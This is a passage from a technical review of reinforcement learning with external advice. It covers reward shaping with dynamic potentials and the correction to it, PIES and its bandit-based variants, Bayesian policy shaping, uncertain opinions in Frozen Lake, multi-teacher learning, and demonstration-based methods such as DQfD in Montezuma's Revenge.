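Here β is the step size. The agent uses the latest values of Φ as potentials, adds the resulting bonus to the task reward, and uses Sarsa to learn its Q-values from the total.

The minus sign makes the bonus equal the adviser's reward, R†. Once Φ has settled, the bracket averages zero, so Φ(s, a) equals −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging shows that the bonus, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals R†(s, a) on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed policy invariance. By their derivation, the bonuses shift each Q-value by the initial potential, which is 0, so the agent has nothing to add back and can choose the action with the highest Q-value.

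They tested the method on a 20×20 grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner and an adviser who gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. As in the bicycle example, an agent can keep collecting reward without making progress, here by stepping left without penalty and then right for another 1. Agents that received the adviser's reward directly did this, and they took longer to reach the goal as training went on. Agents given dynamic advice learned much faster than agents given no advice.

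In a second task, the agent pushed a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it for up to 10,000 steps, and the adviser rewarded pushes towards the side where the pole was leaning. With the best discount factor for each method, and averaged over 50 runs of 100 episodes, the agent kept the pole up for 3,122 steps without advice, 6,821 with the adviser's reward added directly and 9,181 with dynamic advice. When all three methods used a discount factor of 0.8, dynamic advice still did best, at 5,228 steps compared with 3,405 for the direct reward.

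However, the two theoretical claims are hard to reconcile. If the bonus ends up equal to the adviser's reward, the agent learns from the sum of the task reward and the adviser's reward, which can change the best policy, as the bicycle example shows. Both advisers here were helpful, so the experiments did not test the effect of a bad one.

### The term that does not cancel

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. Harutyunyan is one of the co-authors. The original derivation adds up the bonuses from the first move of training, when every potential is 0. But the agent makes decisions throughout training, and the bonuses that matter for a decision at time t are those from t onwards:

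[γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(s″, a″) − Φₜ₊₁(s′, a′)] + …

All the terms cancel except −Φₜ(s, a), the current potential of the action. By then the agent has been revising Φ for many moves, and its values differ between actions. Starting Φ at zero therefore protects only the first decision. To recover the best policy, the agent must choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a).

A changing potential is safe if it depends only on the state, as Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012, because the leftover term is then the same for every action. Bahrpeyma describes a case where the bonus is still easy to miscalculate. Designers often reduce a bonus's weight as training proceeds, and the natural way is to multiply the whole bonus by the current weight. Suppose the agent enters a state with a potential of 10 when the weight is 1 and leaves when the weight is 0.9. Ignoring the discount,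 it gains 10 on arrival but loses only 9 on departure. For the two amounts to match, the potential on arrival must be multiplied by the next weight.

### The four squares

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on a 2×2 grid. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.3. The adviser gives 1 for every move away from the goal.

With a discount factor of 0.3, an agent next to the goal can step in and earn 1. If it steps away and comes straight back, it reaches the goal two moves later, which is worth 0.3² = 0.09. But stepping away also earns the adviser's 1, so the learned value of that move approaches 1.09 and the agent prefers it. If the agent steps away every time, it collects 1 on every second move, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.09), or about 1.10, and it never reaches the goal. The potential of stepping away is −1 for an agent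 that then goes straight to the goal. Adding this potential to the learned value reduces it from 1.09 to 0.09, so the agent steps into the goal. This is a mild test because the discount factor is low; at 0.9, the endless loop would be worth 5.3.

In 50 runs, the original method failed to settle on the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues raised the initial share of random moves from 10% to 30% and then 50% to rule out too little exploration as the cause, but the method still failed. The corrected version, which adds the current potential back, found the best policy despite the bad advice.

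They then replaced the adviser with one who rewarded moves towards the goal. The corrected agent still found the best policy, but to their surprise it took longer than an agent with no advice. They attribute this to the potential the agent adds back being more negative than the earlier ones that went into its rewards. The first recommended move shows the effect. With the step sizes used here (0.2 for Q and 0.1 for Φ), the agent takes the move, receives the adviser's reward of 1 and lowers Φ for that move from 0 to −0.1. The bonus it receives is 0, because it depends on potentials that were still 0, so Q does not change. The sum Q + Φ is now −0.1 for the recommended move and 0 for the others, so the agent avoids the move the next time. Q eventually compensates, but until then the corrected method steers the agent away from whatever the adviser recommends, which helps only when the adviser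 is wrong.

### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which never alters the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone. Separately, it learns Φ, the long-run value of following the advice. The version in Behboudian (2020), a master's thesis of the same title, drops the reversed sign, so a high Φ means that the adviser approves. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

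Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent acts on Q alone.

| Method | What the agent maximizes | Adviser who points away from the goal | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic potential-based advice | Q, learned with the bonus | Fails to settle on the best policy | Faster than no advice on the 20×20 grid and the cart |
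| Corrected version | Q, learned with the bonus, plus the current potential | Finds the best policy | Slower than no advice on the 2×2 grid |
| PIES | Q, learned without a bonus, plus a fading share of the advice | Finds the best policy | Slightly faster on the 2×2 grid, clearly faster on the other two tasks |

PIES resembles the Q + βĤ methods of Knox and Stone, which also add a fading term when the agent picks an action. But Ĥ predicts the trainer's immediate reaction, while Φ also adds up her future rewards. Behboudian and colleagues consider this more general, since the agent can consider the long-term consequences of the advice. However, counting future rewards brings back the problem of excessive praise. On the 20×20 grid, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 moves to go, moving right and continuing to the goal collects advice worth 18.2. Moving left first collects 18.8, because the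 longer route contains more rewarded moves. PIES still learned this grid faster than an agent without advice, and the fading limits how long a preference for the longer route could last.

The guarantee holds for any advice, even random advice, because the agent eventually stops using it. It also requires the agent to keep exploring after the advice ends, since Sarsa finds the best policy only if it continues to try every action in every state. A bad adviser can keep the agent away from the goal until the period of high exploration is over. Behboudian notes in the thesis that poor advice will probably harm early learning, whatever happens later.

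The harm from bad advice depends on C. On the 2×2 grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 and reported the best one for each adviser, which was 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. The bad advice was therefore gone by the sixth episode and the good advice by the fifty-first. They say they chose how quickly the advice faded according to its quality. A user who knew that quality beforehand would hardly need the method, since she could ignore the bad adviser. The experiment shows that some value of C works well for each adviser, but it does not test a single value on both, as a user who couldn't tell them apart would need to use.

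### Letting the results decide

Two of the same researchers, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), took up this problem in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the fixed schedule with a choice at the start of each episode. The agent either acts on Q or follows the advice, and compares the returns. This is a two-armed bandit, the standard model of choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

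Ordinary bandit methods assume that each machine's average payout stays the same. Here Q starts out useless and improves, while a mediocre adviser may be better on the first day and worse by the end. A method that goes by past averages can stay with the adviser too long. Satsangi and Behboudian propose three alternatives:

- Lazy PIES tosses a coin before each episode until the adviser's average return falls below that of Q, then drops the adviser for good.
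- Racing PIES also tosses a coin, but it forecasts the future returns of both options and drops the adviser only when its most optimistic forecast is below the most pessimistic one for Q.
- UCB-PIES always takes the option with the higher optimistic forecast, which includes an allowance for options it has rarely tried.

The forecasts come from small neural networks that can only predict rising returns, because the method assumes that a learning agent doesn't get worse. In a simplified test, one option always returned about 0.5 and the other improved slowly to a ceiling between 0.05 and 0.95. UCB-PIES identified the better option in all four versions of the test. Without the constraint, a run of bad luck could lead the method to abandon the improving option.

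The main test used a 20×20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal, a penalty of 0.1 per move and a limit of 2,000 moves. One adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, and all three methods learned faster with this advice than an agent without it. Another adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. Lazy PIES stopped using this advice almost immediately, while the other two methods were slightly delayed in finding the best policy.

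The third adviser, well-meaning but mistaken, led the agent east to a nearer exit worth only 5. That route returns about 3, while the best route returns about 96. But an untrained agent that wanders until time runs out gets −200, so this adviser looks excellent at first. A simple bandit that usually picked the option with the better record never stopped following the advice. UCB-PIES found the best policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice, while Racing PIES took longer to stop using the adviser. Satsangi and Behboudian do not report how Lazy PIES did with this adviser.

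They also used trained agents as advisers for agents with neural networks. All three methods sped up learning on the cart, and UCB-PIES helped the most. In the video game Pong, where they tried only UCB-PIES, the agent needed fewer episodes than one without advice.

This answers much of the objection about C, since nobody has to say in advance whether the adviser is good. The theory behind the forecasts is weaker than the results, because it assumes that the returns from one option don't depend on how often the agent has tried the other. Yet the advice speeds up learning because Q improves during the episodes in which the agent follows the advice. Satsangi and Behboudian call their assumptions strong, but the guarantee of Racing PIES doesn't depend on them, because Racing PIES never drops Q. They did not compare the new methods with PIES on a fixed schedule, so it is still unclear how much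 performance is lost by not knowing the adviser's quality. All three methods also need returns that differ. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, both options return 0 until the first success, and Lazy PIES would give a bad adviser half of all episodes until then.

### Bonuses that the agent pays back

More recent work returns to the original aim of adding an arbitrary bonus to the reward safely. Most of it concerns curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, but the mathematical problem is the same. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues, Generalized Reward Matching, that gives the agent a bonus now and subtracts it before the episode ends, increasing the amount subtracted to offset the discount. At a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 1 requires subtracting 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, three moves later. Each bonus and its subtraction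 then cancel out over the episode, so the agent can't gain bonus reward by going around a loop. The method works only in tasks with episodes that end.

In 2025 the same group published a method without that restriction. It compares the agent's own estimates of task reward and bonus, and adjusts the bonus just enough that an action that is worse for the task can't score higher overall than a better one. In Montezuma's Revenge the method kept the benefit of curiosity, whereas the group's earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. The proof assumes that training settles on stable policies, and the correction relies on value estimates that are poor at the start of training.

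Müller and Kudenko (2026) avoid the problem of arbitrary rewards by learning a potential directly from the preferences of a model that compares images. When they update the potential, they recompute the bonuses in the agent's replay buffer. Bahrpeyma points out that each recomputed bonus must use the new potential for both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters, or the terms no longer cancel. Even a correct update changes the reward the agent learns from, and the invariance theorem does not cover how that change affects learning.

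## Uncertain opinions and unreliable tips in grid worlds

The methods in the previous section turn a trainer's advice into a reward or a value whose size someone has to choose. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed treating each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, requires the designer to supply one number, the probability C that a verdict is correct.

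### Counting approvals

Suppose C is 0.8. A right action then gets an approval 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by four, and each disapproval divides them by four. If the odds start out even and the trainer has given Δ more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that the action is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

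With Δ = 3 the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. Only the difference between approvals and disapprovals matters, so 23 approvals and 20 disapprovals give the same result as three approvals and none. The verdicts carry no information when C is 0.5, and below that an approval counts as evidence against the action. If the agent knows which kind of trainer it has, one who is always wrong is therefore as useful as one who is always right.

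Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has a single best action in mind for each state. In a grid with four moves, if the trainer approves "right" three times and gives no feedback on the other moves, "right" gets a weight of 64 and each of the others gets 1. An agent following the advice alone would therefore choose "right" 95.5% of the time. The agent multiplies these weights by the probabilities from its own experience, so even if its experience favours "up" over "right" by nine to one, the combined weights favour "right" by 64 to 9.

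The formula assumes that the trainer knows the right answer and that errors occur at random between her intention and what the agent receives. But a trainer who is mistaken about where the goal is will approve the same wrong move three times, and the agent will be 98.5% sure that the move is right. An agent that knew she always repeats her verdict on a move would count only one of the three approvals and be 80% sure.

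Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on miniature versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program as the trainer so that they could set its reliability. They compared it with three methods that convert the trainer's verdicts into numbers. On a scale where 0 is the unadvised agent and 1 is the best possible total, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when the trainer judged every move correctly. The best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When only 55% of the verdicts were correct, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as the unadvised agent (−0.01), while the other methods scored between −0.33 and −2.87. When the trainer judged half the moves and was right 80% of the time, Advise had the highest score in Frogger. In Pac-Man it scored 0.13, below the 0.25 of a method that adds the feedback to the Q-values when choosing an action.

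This robustness comes partly from Advise being given the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for a perfect trainer. When the true reliability was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it lost nearly all the benefit of the advice. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. Taken literally, C = 1 rules out an action after one net disapproval. The trainer could not then correct a mistaken disapproval, because she only judges actions the agent performs.

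### Human trainers and a stubborn program

Researchers can't adjust people's mistakes as they can a program's. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, had 26 volunteers judge the moves in recorded games of Pac-Man, then fed the judgements to Advise with C set to 0.7. They compared the volunteers with a program given one winning strategy. Over 1,000 games on each of two boards, agents averaged 426 and 354 points without a teacher, 444 and 372 with the program, and 462 and 413 with the volunteers.

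The program did worse because it was systematically biased, marking any departure from its own strategy as wrong even when the move was another way to win. The volunteers accepted several ways of winning. Their feedback was less useful when the experimenters told them that the agent would take silence as approval, and the averages fell to 447 and 371, close to the program's. Cederborg and colleagues also concede that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again, which would violate the formula's assumption that errors are independent.

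The form of the advice also affects its accuracy. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) asked twenty students to train an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Ten rated the car's last action and ten recommended the next one. The recommendations were about twice as accurate as the ratings. Bignold and colleagues suspect delay is the reason. A recommendation to go left is usually still correct if it arrives late, but a late rating is often applied to the wrong action. The recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes.

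### Opinions that include doubt

The number C describes a trainer's reliability as a whole, so it can't distinguish the tips she is sure of from her guesses. A probability attached to each tip doesn't fully solve this, because "50%" could mean that the evidence is balanced or that she has no idea. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use subjective logic, which keeps the two apart. An opinion about a statement consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, the probability to assume in the absence of any opinion. The projected probability of the statement is

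P = b + a·u

Their test task is Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent earns 1 for reaching the far corner and 0 for everything else. Some squares are holes, which end the episode. Before training starts, the adviser rates squares from −2 to +2, and the base rate is 0.25 because the agent has four moves. An adviser who is certain that a square is bad has b = 0, d = 1 and u = 0, for a projected probability of 0. If her uncertainty is 0.8, she has b = 0 and d = 0.2, and the projected probability is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For a good square, the certain opinion gives 1 and the unsure one gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. (Dagenais and David put the two unsure opinions at 0.4 and 0.6 in their discussion, but that doesn't follow from their formula.)

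The method then combines the opinion with the agent's policy for every move that leads into the square. Because the policy's probabilities have no uncertainty of their own, the general rule simplifies to multiplying the odds of the move by (1 − d) / (1 − b). Suppose a move into the square starts at 25%, and the adviser is half sure that the square is a hole, so that d and u are both 0.5. The odds of the move fall from 1:3 to 1:6, a probability of 0.143. Rescaling the four moves so that they add up to 1 again raises this to 16%. The other rows of the table are calculated in the same way, also starting from 25%.

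| Opinion of the square | Uncertainty | Projected probability | Chance of moving into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.125 | 16% |
| Bad | 0.8 | 0.2 | 22% |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.4 | 28% |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.625 | 35% |
| Good | 0 | 1 | 57% |

In its simplified form, the rule is close to Advise, since both multiply odds. Two advisers who are each half sure of the same hole cut the odds to a quarter, even if both got the idea from the same faulty map. The base rate no longer appears in the rule, so it affects the projected probability but not the agent's behaviour. A certain "bad" removes a move altogether, but a certain "good" leaves the other moves open.

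Dagenais and David trained agents for 10,000 episodes on a 12×12 lake where a fifth of the squares were holes, with thirty runs per setting. Each success earned a reward of 1, so the total reward was the number of successful episodes. An agent without advice averaged 607.

| Uncertainty | Program, all squares | Program, holes and goal only | Person, 10% of squares | Person, 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
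| 0 | 9,386 | 9,444 | 8,908 | 7,576 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 7,835 | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,218 | 4,727 | 1,718 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,089 | 2,738 | 1,360 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 878 | 1,908 | 629 |

Advice from a person who rated about 14 well-chosen squares worked nearly as well as advice from a program that rated the whole map. In another test, two people were each placed at a corner of the map and rated 10% of the squares, with less certainty about squares farther away. Agents averaged 7,552 successes when the advisers were at the start and the goal, and 4,925 when they were at the other two corners. Dagenais and David attribute the difference to reliable advice near the start, which keeps the agent out of the first holes long enough to explore.

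These results are evidence that correct advice helps even when the adviser expresses uncertainty about it. The experimenters varied the stated uncertainty but kept the advice sound, so doubt could only weaken useful guidance, and the best results came at zero uncertainty. Admitting doubt would help when some of the tips are wrong, but the experiment did not include that case.

The follow-up, *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), applies the method to software engineering. A model transformation is a rule that makes one change to a design model, and engineers often need long chains of them. The agent learns which rule to apply next. But the evaluation again used a 12×12 Frozen Lake, with the four moves written as transformation rules. One of the two researchers, who knew the full map, acted as the human adviser.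 The results followed a similar pattern. The unadvised agent averaged 698 successes, and advice from the person, who rated 10% of the squares, raised this to 9,768 at zero uncertainty and 1,126 at 0.8. The advised agent did worse than the unadvised one in one case, when the program that rated only holes and the goal advised it at an uncertainty of 0.8 and it averaged 524 successes.

They report that the gains were statistically significant up to an uncertainty of 0.4 but not at 0.6 or above. This is hard to reconcile with the averages for at least one setting. At 0.6, the program that rated every square averaged 5,094 successes. No run can exceed 10,000 successes, which limits how much the runs can vary, so with thirty runs per setting, a gain of about 4,400 is too large to be due to chance.

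### Why a wrong tip lasts when rewards are rare

If the adviser is certain that the goal is a hole, every move into the goal has a probability of 0, so no episode can succeed. These experiments use policy gradient, which changes the probability of an action in proportion to the reward that follows it. Without any reward, the agent still has its initial policy after 10,000 episodes. If the adviser were only half sure, those moves would keep a probability of 16%, and the first success would begin to correct the adviser's mistake.

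Less extreme errors do damage when they occur in a row. If bad tips reduce the probability of each of three necessary moves from 25% to 5%, the chance of making all three falls by a factor of 125. The agent can't tell from its reward that it is on the wrong track, because wandering, falling into a hole and following bad advice all earn 0. The agents in Pac-Man and Frogger, by contrast, lost a point with every step and 500 when they died, so bad tips soon affected their scores.

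Random exploration can correct such errors if it continues regardless of the advice. An agent that moves at random 10% of the time tries each of four actions on at least 2.5% of its visits to a state. This is enough to correct one bad tip in a state the agent visits often. But if reaching the goal takes three discouraged moves in a row, random exploration produces them only about once in 64,000 attempts. Designers also tend to reduce exploration during training, so an error that remains after the early episodes becomes harder to correct.

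The other solution is to reduce the advice's influence over time, as PIES does. This requires the agent to store the advice separately from what it has learned. Bignold and colleagues point out that a tip has no lasting effect if the agent applies it once and discards it, but advice that the agent keeps and reuses in similar states needs a decay factor. Dagenais and David blend the opinions into the starting policy, so the agent can't reduce their influence separately.

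In *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) keep the agent's policy separate from the advice and multiply the two at each decision. They show that if the advice allows only one action, the agent learns nothing in that state. The combined policy takes that action whatever the agent prefers, so changing those preferences would not change the reward. This suits a safety rule that must always hold, such as one that stops a robot from driving off a table. For ordinary advice, they add 1 to the probability the adviser gives each action. An adviser that is certain about one of four actions then produces weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, which the agent can easily learn to override.

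They tested this in a grid of five rooms, where the adviser was a policy trained before two of the doors were moved. The advised agent learned much faster than one starting afresh, although some of the advice was out of date. When they instead continued training the old policy itself in the new layout, it adapted with great difficulty. Both agents had the same outdated knowledge, but only the advised one could disregard it. The agent also lost a point for each move in this grid, which gave it an early sign that the old route no longer worked.

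### The 60% threshold

Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, tried to measure how good advice has to be. Their student learns to reach a goal in a ten-by-ten grid, but the goal moves every ten episodes, cycling through five positions. Each position has its own teacher, a program trained for that goal. Mesto and Cruz varied the teachers' availability, the chance that the student gets a tip on a given move, and their accuracy, the chance that the tip is the best action. The student follows every tip it gets.

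Without teachers, the student reached the goal in 18.1% of episodes. Teachers with availability and accuracy of 0.2 did not change this rate. With both at 0.6, the student succeeded 52.3% of the time, and with both at 1, 85%. Mesto and Cruz conclude that both have to be at least 0.6. However, they tested only steps of 0.2, so the thresholds could lie between 0.4 and 0.6. They also set the threshold where the average reward rises above zero, and this point depends on the size of the rewards.

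The accuracy threshold depends heavily on how they define a wrong tip. When a teacher errs, it recommends the action it considers worst, which in an open grid is usually a step away from the goal. If the student gets a tip on every move, an accuracy of 0.6 brings it 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 squares closer per move on average, while an accuracy of 0.4 takes it 0.2 squares farther away. The break-even point is therefore close to 0.5 by construction. If wrong tips were random moves, they would roughly cancel out, and even an accuracy of 0.4 would bring the student 0.4 squares closer per move. The worst-action rule is a useful stress test, but the threshold it produces doesn't apply to advisers who err in other ways.

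The moving goal probably raises the availability threshold as well. A student that has just learned one route finds the goal elsewhere ten episodes later. Because its own experience keeps going out of date, it relies on its teachers more than it would if the goal stayed in place.

In a separate test, Mesto and Cruz gave the teachers the wrong location for the goal. An error of about one square raised the success rate from 66% to 77%, while an error of about three squares lowered it to 41%. Mesto and Cruz suggest that small errors make the student explore more widely.

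### Why the student chose the low-reward teacher

In an experiment with a fixed goal, Mesto and Cruz let the student choose among five teachers, each trained with different rewards. In 93.16% of cases it chose the "conservative" teacher, which had the smallest reward for reaching the goal. It chose the "high reward" teacher in 1.49%. The result held in 24 of the 25 combinations of availability and accuracy. They interpret this as an emerging aversion to risk, which might make robots safer.

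But the student chooses a teacher by a fixed rule rather than learning whom to follow. It picks the teacher with the highest total reward so far, without accounting for risk or consistency. The student consults a teacher with a lead more often, and that teacher gets the credit for later successes, so the others have little chance to catch up. Mesto and Cruz describe this feedback loop themselves, explaining that teachers with small step penalties lose less during the early failures and then keep their lead.

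This could explain why a mild teacher beats a harsh one, but the teachers' rewards don't fit the rest of the explanation. The last two columns of this table show each teacher's rewards for the same two journeys, ignoring any penalty for running out of time.

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Reward for any other move | Total for reaching the goal in 18 moves | Total for 100 moves without reaching it |
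|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | −0.1 | 98.3 | −10 |
| Low penalty | 10 | −0.01 | 9.83 | −1 |
| Balanced | 10 | −0.1 | 8.3 | −10 |
| High penalty | 10 | −1 | −7 | −100 |
| Conservative | 5 | −0.05 | 4.15 | −5 |

The "low penalty" teacher has a smaller step penalty than the conservative one and a larger reward at the goal, so its total is higher on any given journey, successful or not. Yet it and the two other intermediate teachers together got only 5.35%, which suggests that small penalties did not decide the student's choice.

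The conservative teacher's rewards are exactly half those of the "balanced" teacher, so both have the same best policy, and the conservative teacher isn't especially cautious either. In a grid without hazards, all five sets of rewards make the shortest route the best one, so the teachers don't really disagree about risk.

Something else must have set the conservative teacher apart. Mesto and Cruz trained the teachers from different starting squares and with different amounts of exploration, so some may have given better advice. Their reward formula also includes a separate timeout penalty for each teacher, but they do not list the values. The order in which the student first consulted the teachers could matter too, because the rule strongly favours an early lead.

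A fairer rule would score every teacher by the same task reward, average that reward over the number of consultations, and have the student keep trying teachers it has rarely used. Doubling all the conservative teacher's rewards after its training could also help separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the advice. The advice would stay the same, so any change in the student's choices would come from the scoring.

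## Human demonstrations in Montezuma's Revenge

The advisers in the previous section commented on single moves or squares. A demonstration records a whole run of moves, so it is most useful when an agent has to get many moves right before it earns any reward. This is the case in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps. To reach the first reward, a key, the player must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. This takes about 70 decisions, according to Lintunen and Machado (2026) in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to Salimans and Chen (2018) in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*.

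### Copying the player

The simplest way to use a demonstration is behaviour cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. It needs no reward and no practice, but the classifier learns only about situations the expert got into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a single mistake can take the learner into unfamiliar situations, where it makes further mistakes.

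A clone that errs 1% of the time in familiar states and never recovers from an error would spend an average of 0.5 steps off course in a 10-step task and 2 in a 20-step task. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the time off course, because a longer task offers more chances to err and leaves more steps after each error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) links this quadratic growth to the inability to get back on track. In Montezuma's Revenge, a clone with the same error rate would make all 70 decisions on the way to the key correctly only half the time.

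Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The clone plays, the expert gives the correct action for each situation the clone reached, and the clone trains again on the enlarged dataset. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes this as a standard method for robots. DAgger requires the expert to remain available, and it ignores the task reward, so the clone cannot learn to outperform the expert.

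The severity of the problem depends on the kind of action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that theorists have found that with a fixed set of actions, as in an Atari game, a different training loss may be enough to stop errors from growing faster with the length of the task. Continuous actions are harder, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the robot's own dynamics are stable.

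### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) combined imitation with the game's reward. Its method, DQfD, builds on a strong version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates action values from the screen. A person played five games of Montezuma's Revenge, scoring between 32,300 and 34,900 points, and the agent received the 17,949 recorded moves in its replay buffer.

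The network first trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates. Then the agent starts playing and learns from a mixture of demonstrated moves and its own. When the replay buffer is full, new moves replace the agent's older ones but never the demonstrations. The agent replays a move more often if its value estimate for that move was far off, and demonstrations get a bonus that makes them more likely to be replayed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent replayed demonstrations increasingly often as training went on. Hester and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations became more useful as the agent reached new rooms.

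Q-learning alone would not work in the first phase. The recordings usually show only one action in each situation, so the network's values for the other actions are arbitrary, and Q-learning would spread any that were too high to earlier states. DQfD therefore adds a margin loss:

J(Q) = max [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, the maximum is over all actions a, and l is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the network assigns a value of 1.0 to the expert's action and 0.9 and 0.5 to two others. Adding the margin changes these to 1.0, 1.7 and 1.3, so the loss is 1.7 - 1.0 = 0.7. The loss is 0 only when the value of the expert's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action. Q-learning losses over one step and ten steps keep the values consistent with the recorded rewards, so the agent can continue learning from those values.

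Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 games. The table shows five of them, with averages over four runs for the three agents.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Pitfall | Video Pinball | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player, best game | 34,900 | 74,456 | 47,821 | 32,420 | 79 |
| Imitation only | 576 | 43,048 | 183 | 10,656 | 3.5 |
| Q-learning without demonstrations | 0.1 | 154 | 0 | 101,340 | 275 |
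| DQfD | 4,638 | 42,457 | 57 | 19,123 | 308 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 4,638 points with demonstrations and almost none without them. The human player scored about seven times as much. DQfD was ahead of ordinary Q-learning in 41 of the 42 games during the first million steps, and Q-learning needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the player's best score in 14 games, while pure imitation never did. But imitation scored slightly more than DQfD in Private Eye and Pitfall, so there is no sign that learning from the reward helped there.

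Two earlier methods that put demonstrations in the replay buffer without a margin loss did much worse than DQfD in Montezuma's Revenge. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later used DQfD with a reward model instead of the game's score.

### The pull of the expert's habits

The margin loss applies to the recorded moves throughout training, so it can preserve the player's mistakes. Suppose the player took an action worth 2.0 when another was worth 2.3. A squared-error loss pulls the two estimates towards these values, while the margin loss pushes the first up and the second down. If both losses have equal weight, their sum is smallest when the estimates are 2.5 and 1.8, and the agent copies the mistake. The agent would choose the better action only if the squared-error loss had more than three times the weight of the margin loss. *Reinforcement Learning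 from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) describes DQfD as assuming near-optimal demonstrations.

The player's habits may have held DQfD back in Video Pinball, where it scored less than a fifth of what the same kind of learner achieved without demonstrations. The person's play was far from the best possible. However, DQfD also differs from the other learner in its pre-training and regularization, so the player's habits may not be the whole cause. Weak demonstrations did not do this kind of harm in Breakout, where the player never scored more than 79 points and DQfD scored 308.

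Even good recordings leave out most of the situations in a game. A skilled player rarely gets into the trouble a beginner does, so the recordings rarely show how to get out of it. The margin loss doesn't apply to situations outside the recordings, where the agent depends on its own rewards and on how well the network generalizes. People may also use information that the agent can't see. In most games, the imitation network could not fully reproduce the player's choices even on the recordings it had trained on.

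### Starting in front of the key

Salimans and Chen started each of their agent's episodes from a position saved in one recorded game. The agent learned only from the game's score and did not imitate the demonstrator. To learn to reach the first key, for example, it started right in front of the key, where it needed only one jump. Once at least 20% of attempts matched the score the demonstrator got from that point on, training moved the start slightly earlier, to the ladder, then to the skull, and so on back to the beginning of the game.

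They use a simpler task to show why this helps. An agent follows a path along a cliff, and at each step one of two actions leads forward and the other leads over the edge. On a path of 20 steps, a random agent succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it starts one step from the end, it succeeds half the time, and each time the start moves back a step, the agent has only one new move to learn. The total training time then grows with the square of the path's length instead of exponentially.

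The recorded game scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. Salimans and Chen, who were novices at the game, made it with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. After two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors, the agent scored 74,500. It collected diamonds they had missed and used a key that reappears after a while, which they hadn't known about. The recording supplied only the starting positions, so the agent was free to improve on it.

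This method does not change the reward, and by the end of training the agent is playing the original game from the beginning, so the best policy is the same as before. The agent may still fail to find that policy if the best route is very different from the recorded one, since nearly all its practice starts from points along the recorded one. The trained agent was also fragile, and its average score fell to about 10,000 when Salimans and Chen made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. The method worked much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall. It also depends on restoring saved positions, which is easy in a simulator but rarely practical with a physical robot.

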